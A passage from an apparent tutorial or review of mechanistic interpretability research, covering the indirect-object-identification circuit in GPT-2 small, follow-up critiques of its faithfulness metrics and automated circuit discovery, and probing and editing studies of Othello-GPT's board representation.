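This is the 13% shortfall behind the circuit's 87% score. But the researchers tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative heads, the backup heads and three weaker heads, and it differed from the model by only 0.1. So a circuit that omits half the known heads can match the model's output more closely than the full circuit.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this difference should be small:

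|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

If K is the three name movers, the model can still use its backup heads, so a circuit that lacks backup heads would do much worse than the model and fail the test. There are about 67 million possible sets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. The full circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the 13-head circuit did not.

They then searched for sets of heads that would make the circuit fail, by repeatedly drawing ten random heads from the circuit and removing whichever one widened the gap most. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test. The researchers could not tell what was missing, because such sets mix heads from different classes. One set contained 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, which come from three classes.

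**Minimality** requires every head to make a difference in at least some situation. For each head v, there should be a set K of other heads for which this difference is large:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

With the other two duplicate-token heads removed, the circuit scores 1.90, and removing head 0.1 as well cuts this to 0.60. The difference of 1.30 is 37% of the full model's score, so head 0.1 clearly matters. Wang and colleagues found a suitable set of other heads to remove when testing each head, but for the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 the difference was only about 1%. Counting this as a pass is lenient, especially since they could choose the set that suited each head.

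All three tests leave the MLP layers in place, so they don't measure what those layers contribute. Removing any single MLP layer after the first has little effect, but removing all of them except the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model prefers the wrong name. The circuit does not explain why the model needs these layers as a group.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the right name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. The result supports the account, although the researchers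 admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

### Working without a known algorithm

In modular addition, researchers can compare the network with exact mathematics, such as the identities for adding angles. Each sentence in the name task has a right answer, but no theory predicts how a language model should find it. The three-step algorithm is the researchers' summary, and one could not predict from "remove the repeated name" that the model would use a pointer, an induction head or a head that lowers the right answer's score.

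The learner also has to define the task for GPT-2 small by choosing templates, objects and contrast sentences, and these choices affect which heads appear to matter. Modular addition doesn't require this, because the network's inputs are a complete, fixed list. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification partly because it has a simple algorithm that people can understand, so their success doesn't show that most of the model's abilities would be as easy to explain.

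Most of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, also affect the prediction of the next token in sequences of repeated random tokens, so their labels describe only what they do in these sentences. The explanation also has no obvious point of completion. Later researchers have used this circuit to study self-repair and to test automated searches for circuits. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name.

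## Did the account of the name-choosing circuit hold up?

Later researchers confirmed the main route that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small, in which information about the repeated name travels from the second "John" to the final "to". But several heads turned out to have roles that don't match their labels, and the circuit's 87% faithfulness score depends heavily on how faithfulness is measured. Others have described the same behaviour with far fewer parts.

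### What the negative heads do

Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowers the correct name's logit, but could only guess why. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the head on ordinary web text instead of name sentences. It found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour repeating "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and makes it less likely, which helps the correct word, "war". This behaviour usually helps the model, but in the name task it lowers the probability of the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", which is also already in the text, so the head suppresses it.

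Part of the evidence comes directly from the weights. For every token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would output if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, it would attend most to an earlier copy of the same token.

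These calculations simplify what happens in real text, so the researchers also removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's output averaged out)

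The result was 76.9%, but this covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which makes up most of its influence on the model's loss. The account also doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a word or how strongly.

Wang and colleagues had speculated that negative heads limit the model's confidence. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turned the model from overconfident to underconfident, but McDougall and colleagues note that the head's influence on confidence could be a side effect. The head may instead have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers. They also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia, a family of open language models trained without dropout, so copy suppression can develop without dropout.

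### Are the backup heads really backups?

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in this circuit. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, these two heads accounted for 39% of the total rise in later heads' contributions.

The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name and raise its logit when the name movers stop copying it. It is still unclear what they respond to. When the researchers removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit for "Mary", most backup heads behaved much as before.

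Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for a general explanation of self-repair. They attributed it partly to the final normalisation step and partly to a few neurons, and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is a response that was there all along. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish a later head that switches on after the damage from one that always responds in proportion to the ablated component's signal. The researchers therefore changed the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps, using pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged. A setting of λ = 1 leaves the heads' normal output in place, λ = −1 substitutes their output from the other sentence, and λ = 0 is halfway between. They then fitted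 a line to each later head's effect on the answer:

effect = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the name movers, and γ is how strongly the head responds to them. A standby head would do little until the signal fell far enough, while a head that always responds would give a straight line.

Seven of the ten heads that the change could reach responded linearly, all with negative slopes, so each supported the right name less as the name movers' signal grew stronger. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.127. Head 10.0 also had a negative slope even though it is a name mover, so a negative slope doesn't mean that a head opposes the answer overall. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. The response of 11.10 was curved, but became linear when the researchers also controlled 10.7, which passes much of the name movers' influence on to 11.10.

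This makes "backup" a misleading label for several of these heads, and it fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that these heads attend less to a name while the name movers copy it. But the test involved only ten heads, including 11.6, which Wang and colleagues had not listed as a backup. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the unmodified model, two heads that had followed the line no longer passed, while one head that the name movers cannot influence passed. They acknowledge that some components could still be inactive until an ablation switches them on.

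### What does the 87% measure?

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test while changing one choice at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | rises substantially |
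| Use activations from a single three-name sentence instead of an average | falls |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | falls |
| Use more sentences to calculate the average | rises |
| Test "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | rises |
| Average the percentages for each sentence instead of dividing the overall averages | rises |

The first change matters most, because ablating connections at the specified positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. With that change, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did.

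The last change can make a large difference. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average of 2 by the model's average of 2.25 gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

The original 87% is also an overall figure for sentences whose individual scores varied widely. The middle half of the scores could span about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get that large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model well on average partly because scores that are too high offset others that are too low.

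Some of these choices have no single correct answer, because the ablation method partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros can remove the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include whatever produces that information. Replacing them with averages over other name sentences preserves it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. The 87% is a valid result for one test, but not a fixed property of the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used exactly the same method, so their scores are not directly comparable.

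Even averaging over a fixed set of sentences does not have the same effect on every sentence. Ahmad and colleagues calculated where the averages for the two main name movers fell on their λ scale. The average was outside the range from −1 to 1 in 8% of sentence pairs for head 9.9 and in 40% for head 9.6.

### Can patching create a false mechanism?

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within an activation to find where a model stores a fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that patching a direction can change the model's answer even when the model does not normally use that direction.

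For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 when the answer is "John" and 1 when it is "Mary", but it has no effect on later layers. The second is normally always 0, but changing it would change the answer. The activations are therefore (−1, 0) for "John" and (1, 0) for "Mary". An experimenter patches the direction (1, 1) from the "Mary" activation into the "John" activation. To make the two activations match along this direction, the patch adds 1 to both "John" numbers, giving (0, 1). The answer changes because the second number is no longer 0. The experimenter could easily conclude that the direction (1, 1) stores the name, although the only number that normally differs between the names has no effect on the answer.

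Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small while studying the name task. Patching it shifted the answer, but most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore. They also found a direction in the residual stream without this problem. So the illusion casts doubt on some claims about where the model stores information, but it doesn't undermine the whole circuit, which Wang and colleagues found by patching complete head outputs.

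In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this argument. They showed that Makelov and colleagues' definition would also count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and argued that the examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides accept that a successful patch needs careful interpretation. It is useful to split the direction into the part that varies with the input and the part that affects the output, and test each separately, although Wu and colleagues give reasons not to reject an explanation because of this test alone.

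### Other sentences, tasks and models

Wang and colleagues had already made the model err by repeating the right name as well as the wrong one. Even then, the model preferred the right name about three-quarters of the time, which the rule "remove the repeated name" does not explain.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts of this kind. It kept all its original components and needed only some extra input connections. It also worked where the three-step algorithm should have failed, which the researchers traced to special treatment of the second mention of the subject ("John" in our example). These results support the list of heads but show that the three-step algorithm doesn't fully describe what they do.

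The account also doesn't explain why GPT-2 small so often fails to produce the right name after "the keys". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* investigates this with a sparse autoencoder. One of the autoencoder's features, labelled as relating to cryptographic keys, was active almost only in these sentences, which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of the word. But accuracy on these sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4% after the feature was deleted. The problem is real, since the failure rate stayed between 75% and 93% in five runs with different random sentences, though its cause is still unknown. This feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one of those runs.

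Some heads are useful beyond the name task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied GPT-2 medium on questions about the colours of objects in a list. About 78% of the attention heads in the circuit for this task also belonged to the name circuit. The model was poor at the colour task, partly because the heads that suppress wrong answers in the name task did not do so here. When the researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads to act as they do in the name task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is strong evidence that they understood what these heads do, since they used their explanation to improve the model's performance on a different task.

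The particular heads can still change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities and the types of head that support them appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes lost their roles to others later in training, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. A learner who finds a name mover in one version of a model can expect a similar head in another version, though not necessarily in the same place.

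### Three heads, two heads or a few dimensions

One beginner project on Nanda's list was to look for the name circuit in GPT-2-style models trained at Stanford. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these models with GPT-2 small. The five share an architecture and training recipe but have different random seeds.

The researchers took pairs of sentences that differ only in which name repeats, so their right answers differ. While the model processed one sentence, they replaced the outputs of a few heads at the final token with those from the other sentence. They then counted how often this made the other sentence's answer more likely than the original one. For each model, they tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 sentence pairs. They also tested every head in the model, individually and in pairs.

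| Model | Success with the best single head | Best two | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Stanford, seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Stanford, seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Stanford, seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Stanford, seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
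| Stanford, seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

All six models normally rank the right name above the wrong one at least 98.9% of the time. Head numbers do not correspond between models, so head 10.7 in seed 49 has no special connection to the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small.

The three heads in GPT-2 small are all among the four that Wang and colleagues called S-inhibition heads. This independently supports their claim that these heads carry the decisive information to the end of the sentence. It does not reduce the 26-head circuit to three heads, because the rest of the model keeps running during the test and the name movers still have to produce the answer.

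The count also depends on the threshold. The three heads in GPT-2 small only just pass at 90%, and at 95% the model needs four. During the second half of its training, one Stanford model went from needing two heads at the 95% threshold to three and then back to two, even though its accuracy changed little. GPT-2 small may also differ from the other five models because of its training data or procedure, not just its random seed.

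Confirming a result this close to the threshold takes a lot of data. To confirm that three heads are enough in GPT-2 small, with at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, He and colleagues needed a median of about 94,000 interventions. For the three Stanford models that passed comfortably, fewer than 700 were enough. Researchers more often test candidate circuits on a fixed batch of sentences and accept any that pass. With 100 sentences, this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 it still did so 16% of the time.

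In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for small sets of directions in the residual stream that different models might share, rather than studying individual heads. The method picks directions along which activations vary strongly between sentences and which also strongly affect the answer. Schiffman applied it to six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

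In every model, two sets of directions controlled the choice, one at the repeated name and one at the final token. Together they spanned 16 to 143 dimensions, or 1.6% to 4.8% of the residual stream's width. Schiffman scored the models' preferences from 0 to 1, where 1 means the preferences always separate the two answers correctly, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the preferences are always reversed. Keeping only these directions at the two positions preserved the behaviour, with scores above 0.99. Removing them lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.69. Reversing the directions at either position made the models choose the wrong name, with scores below 0.07.

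Schiffman then fitted a linear map for each model that predicts the state at the final token from the state at the repeated name. To test the maps, Schiffman swapped the state at the repeated name with that of a partner sentence. On average, a model's own map predicted 77% of the resulting change at the final token. Another model's map predicted 60%, and a map fitted with the models' activations wrongly matched predicted none.

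This result agrees with Wang and colleagues' account of what information moves and where, and extends it to models in which nobody has mapped a full circuit of heads. The result doesn't explain how attention heads detect the repetition or copy the right name. Schiffman also had to choose in advance the task, the sentence pairs and the output to measure, so the method alone can't identify which computations a model performs.

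### The circuit as an answer key

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced the ACDC algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards, ablating one connection at a time. If this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the connection out of the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

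ACDC's developers tested it against published circuits that they treated as correct, including the name-choosing circuit. They checked how many of each circuit's connections ACDC found and how many connections it included that were not in the circuit.

But this answer key is incomplete, since the circuit failed Wang and colleagues' hardest test and leaves the role of the MLP layers unexplained. It may also include heads that barely matter. Suppose an automated method returns 26 heads and 20 of them are in the published circuit. The other six could be mistakes or heads the researchers missed, but they lower the method's score either way. A method that reproduced the published circuit's errors would score higher than one that corrected them.

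Some methods look only for components that support the right answer, so they can miss the negative heads, as McDougall and colleagues warned. Comparing their results with the published circuit can reveal this omission. A high score can be misleading if developers have repeatedly adjusted their method on this one task, or if an AI agent reproduces the published circuit from its training data.

Knowing a network's algorithm completely does not guarantee a correct list of the parts that belong to its circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiler that turns a short program into a network. One of these networks calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries each character's position. Replacing the positions with zeros breaks the program, but replacing them with the positions from another input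 changes nothing, because they are the same in both inputs.

ACDC's developers had included this connection in the answer key, which matched the zero method. But ACDC and the two methods they compared it with used replacements from other inputs, or approximated them, so they would not be expected to find it. Miller and colleagues changed the key to match these replacements, and also made the other two methods test connections instead of whole components. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. Part of the apparent failure came from judging the methods against a key based on a different kind of replacement.

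The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) relies less on hand-made circuits. The name task is one of its four tasks. For ordinary language models, the benchmark scores circuits of many sizes by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. This avoids penalising a method for finding something that Wang and colleagues missed, but the scores still depend on the choice of ablation. The benchmark uses overlap with a known circuit only for a model that researchers trained to contain one. Methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients, or learn which connections to keep, did best.

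The published circuit has remained a reference point. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, developed a method that adds random noise to all the heads at once and learns how much each can receive before the model's output changes. For head i, the new activation is

λᵢ × original activation + (1 − λᵢ) × noise

and the method keeps the heads with the highest values of λᵢ. It needs no contrast sentences, and Bian and colleagues report that it found smaller and more faithful circuits than earlier methods. Even so, the first question in their evaluation was whether it could reproduce circuits from previous work, and they chose the name task because others had already studied it.

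The test by He and colleagues can check a proposed set of heads without knowing the correct set in advance. It needs only the proposed set and the results of swapping those heads' outputs on new sentences, so it works equally well for heads chosen by a person or an algorithm. One successful example shows that a set is large enough, but researchers must rule out every smaller set to show that it is the smallest possible. In the newer language models that He and colleagues tested, ruling out all pairs of heads took between about 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per task.

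## Does a model trained on Othello moves keep track of the board?

GPT-2 small's input contains both names, but Othello-GPT has a harder problem because its input doesn't include the colours of the discs. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the model computes the colours anyway or predicts legal moves only from patterns in the move lists.

### Why the move list is not the board

Every move must trap at least one opposing disc, and the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require the player to flip all the discs the move traps. Black moves first, and a player who can't flip anything has to pass.

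In the Federation's sample game, white discs start on D4 and E5 and black discs on E4 and D5. Black plays C4, which traps the disc on D4 between C4 and E4 and turns it black. White replies with C3, which traps the same disc on the diagonal between C3 and E5 and turns it white again. The move list is now "C4, C3", with no record that the disc on D4 changed colour twice.

The occupied squares are easy to work out from the list of moves, since discs never move or leave the board. The colours are much harder to work out, because a disc can flip many times and a move can flip discs several squares away. A person would update the board after each move, but a transformer can't loop like this, as Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023). Othello-GPT has only eight layers in which to compute the effect of up to 59 moves.

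### Why random games?

Li and colleagues trained one version of the model on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Expert players choose good moves, so a model can predict many of them by learning popular openings and strategy. In random games, the model only needs to learn which moves are legal, because the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every other move none.

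The top-scoring move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the version trained on championship games and 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games. The set of random games was also about 180 times larger, so the difference may be due more to the amount of data than to strategy.

To test whether the model was relying on memorised games from the twenty million in its training data, Li and colleagues trained another model after removing every game that began with a particular one of Black's four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on test games that included this opening. Some of the test boards could have come up in training, because different move orders can lead to the same board, but no sequence of moves that began with the missing opening could have.

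Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, retested the released model and found that its top choice was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions. Its top choice was legal slightly less often after a pass (98.67%), which the move list doesn't record. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the model gives to illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58, so the model is less reliable near the end than its 0.01% error rate for top choices suggests.

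### The first probes

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations after each layer. Some of the probes were linear. The others had an extra layer of ReLU neurons, which let them combine activations in more complicated ways. The table shows the percentage of squares they classified correctly:

| Probe and network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
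|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| Linear, trained | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Nonlinear, untrained | 74.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Nonlinear, trained | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |

A probe that always answered "empty" would score about 53%. One that recognised every empty square but guessed disc colours at random would score about 76%. The linear probes scored only slightly higher, so they had learned very little about colour.

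The nonlinear probes classified up to 98.3% of squares correctly. They scored less than 75% on the untrained network, so the probes were not just computing the board from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained model represents the board, but in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Editing the board

The probes showed that the activations contain the board, but did not show that the model uses it. In an essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), Li compares the model to a crow that hears two people calling out their Othello moves and starts calling out legal moves too. One player finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current board. To test whether the crow relies on the seeds, a player rearranges them and listens for a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

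The equivalent experiment on Othello-GPT starts with an unfinished game and changes one square in the model's representation, for example from white to black. Li and colleagues used the nonlinear probe to calculate how to adjust the activations x at the latest move:

x′ = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error on the edited board)

Here α sets the size of each adjustment. They repeated this until the probe's output matched the edited board. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use earlier information that the edit did not change, and the next layer sometimes changed the square back. Editing the fourth layer and every layer after it worked best. Starting earlier disturbed layers that did not yet represent the board reliably, and starting later left too few layers for the model to compute moves from the edited board.

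They tested 1,000 edits to the model's activations that led to boards a real game could reach and 1,000 that led to boards no legal game can produce, such as two separate groups of discs. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the model's N highest-scoring moves and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Without the edit, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the first set and 2.59 on the second. With the edit, these averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Each illegal move included takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors, so an average of 0.12 is about one wrong move for every 17 boards.

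The impossible boards are the stronger test because no sequence of moves leads to them, so the model could not have learned in training which moves tend to follow them. Its predictions still fitted the edited boards, which is good evidence that later layers work out legal moves from the represented board.

Li and colleagues also flipped one disc at a time to see how much each affected the probability of a particular move. In the model trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

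### Black and white, or mine and yours?

The editing results convinced Nanda that the representation was real, but not that it was nonlinear. Later layers mostly compute weighted sums, so they can more easily use a feature that lies along a single direction. Many interpretability methods also depend on features having this form. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing extra computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original paper, thought the representation itself was nonlinear.

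Nanda found the answer in a weekend project of about 20 hours, and did not begin with probes. Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one, which made a move to C1 illegal. Copying the activation of a single neuron from the original game restored 75% of the effect on the logit for C1. (Nanda numbers the columns from zero, so the original notes call this square C0.)

When Black was about to move, the neuron responded to a white disc on D2 and a black disc on E3. When White was about to move, it responded to the same pattern with the colours swapped. In both cases, playing on C1 would trap the opponent's disc on D2. The neuron was therefore easy to understand if discs were labelled "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours", but not if they were labelled black and white.

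The Federation's opening shows why this matters for a probe. Black's first disc, on C4, stays black when White replies with C3. After Black's move it is White's turn, so the disc is "yours". After White's reply it is Black's turn, so the same disc is "mine". Suppose the model represents this with a number m, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and represents the turn with a number t, which is 1 for Black and −1 for White. The first two rows below are these two moments, and the other two are for games in which C4 holds a white disc:

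| Disc on C4 | Player to move | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 |

A linear probe for colour would calculate a score um + vt + w, with fixed weights u, v and w, that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black rows add up to 2w, because the other terms cancel, so w must be positive. The scores for the two white rows also add up to 2w, so w must be negative. Since w can't be both, no linear probe can get all four cases right, even though m and t together determine the colour.

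The product of m and t is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A nonlinear probe can compute this product easily because it equals |m + t| − 1 for these values, and ReLU neurons can produce the absolute value, as they do in the Pizza algorithm. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probes had learned something like this.

If this explanation is right, a linear probe should read colour accurately when it is always the same player's turn, because t is then constant. Nanda trained one linear probe on Black's turns and another on White's, leaving out the first and last few moves of each game. Both were almost perfectly accurate. Their directions for colour were nearly opposite, so the two patterns had cancelled each other out in the earlier probe trained on both kinds of turn.

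*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then tested this over whole games. A linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", and about 75% when they were "black", "white" and "empty". Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game scored 61.8%.

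Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and got nearly the same results. After the first layer, accuracy was 75.7% with the colour labels and 90.8% with the new ones. From the sixth layer on, it was about 75% and 99.5%. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes with these labels also work on models trained on games with altered rules or on a mixture of games.

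Garg compared the probes with classifiers that did not use the model's activations. These classifiers were given who had placed each disc and how long ago, but did not work out any flips. They still got about 80% of squares right, more than the 74.5% Garg measured for a linear colour probe. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, so it must have used information about flips that the model had computed.

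### Simpler edits

The new labels also made it much easier to edit the board. Instead of adjusting the activations in many small steps, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one direction to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

To turn an opponent's disc into one of the current player's, d is the probe's "mine" direction for that square. To remove a disc, d is the "empty" direction. They used the same measure of error as Li and colleagues:

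| Edit | No change to activations | Nonlinear method | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simpler method worked at least as well. Its success is stronger evidence for the linear account than probe accuracy alone, because changing the direction changed the model's moves as expected from the direction's label. However, the edit had to cover several layers, and Nanda had to adjust the size of the edit in early attempts at a single layer.

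Nanda and colleagues could then start to trace how the model builds the board. In the first layer, attention heads copy information about earlier moves to the current position. The vector they copy for each played square points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 is exactly opposite). Applied right after these heads, the probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time.

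The model takes more layers to work out who owns each disc. Hazineh and colleagues found that almost all the heads in the third and fourth layers attend either only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's. The model also has a direction that represents whether the latest move flipped a given disc. Subtracting this direction made the model choose moves as if the disc had not flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

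The model probably doesn't rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appeared, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then most of the remaining empty squares may be legal, so a simpler rule could often be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the model's moves in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors on average. Researchers have since disagreed about the extent to which these results show a "world model".

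### How small can the model be?

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller versions, with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, chose a legal move about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board after that model's only layer, about as well as after the first layer of the larger models.

To test whether the models used this information, the researchers took two possible next moves from the same position. They gave the model the second move but edited its activations at one layer to represent the board after the first. If the model used the board representation at that layer, its logits should then resemble those it produced when given the first move.

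In the eight-layer model, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes were most accurate there. The model has probably already used the board information by then. A model with four layers and one head per layer behaved much like the eight-layer model, but the edits did not have the expected effect in the one-layer models.

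Probes can read the board from the one-layer models, but these models don't appear to use it to choose moves. This makes sense because a one-layer model has no later layer that could turn the finished board into a list of legal moves. Training probes alone could therefore mislead a learner into concluding that the small and large models both rely on the board.

### When a probe fails

Li and colleagues correctly found that linear probes can't read black and white well from this model, but they wrongly concluded that its representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are natural labels for someone looking at a board, but the model predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules. Labelling pieces "mine" and "yours" lets it use one set of rules on every turn. Researchers studying modular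 multiplication had made a similar mistake when they put the numbers in their usual order and saw no clear pattern.

A learner whose linear probe fails should therefore consider other labels before deciding that the information is missing. If a nonlinear probe does much better, it may be combining simpler features that the model represents linearly. Splitting the data by something that could reverse the labels, such as whose turn it is, can reveal those features. Looking at what individual neurons respond to also helps, and Nanda found the right labels this way.

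New labels can create a false success if they contain part of the answer. This is not a serious worry in Othello, because turning "black" into "mine" requires only knowing whose turn it is, which you can tell by counting the moves unless someone has passed. With more complicated labels, the comparison with an untrained network and the editing test matter more.

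## What did later studies of the Othello model confirm and correct?

Nanda and colleagues had explained only the first steps of how Othello-GPT works out the board. Later researchers looked for the remaining steps and asked how much the probe results prove and whether other networks learn the same thing.

### A bag of heuristics

In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), an interim report from the MATS mentoring programme, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues found no single procedure for updating the board. Their best guess was that the model combines many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board.

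The first-layer heads that mark squares as occupied divide up the work, with one covering the previous move and another the move before that. Ownership is harder, and here the researchers traced one rule in full:

If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The four squares form a line running in from the edge of the board. "Yours" here refers to the player who has just moved. If that player had a disc on D4 and the opponent had discs on B4 and C4, playing A4 flips the opponent's two discs, so all four now belong to the player who moved.

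A single neuron in the second layer makes this update. A neuron in the first layer suppresses that neuron by default. When B4 appears earlier in the move list, three attention heads switch off the first-layer neuron, which allows the second-layer neuron to fire.

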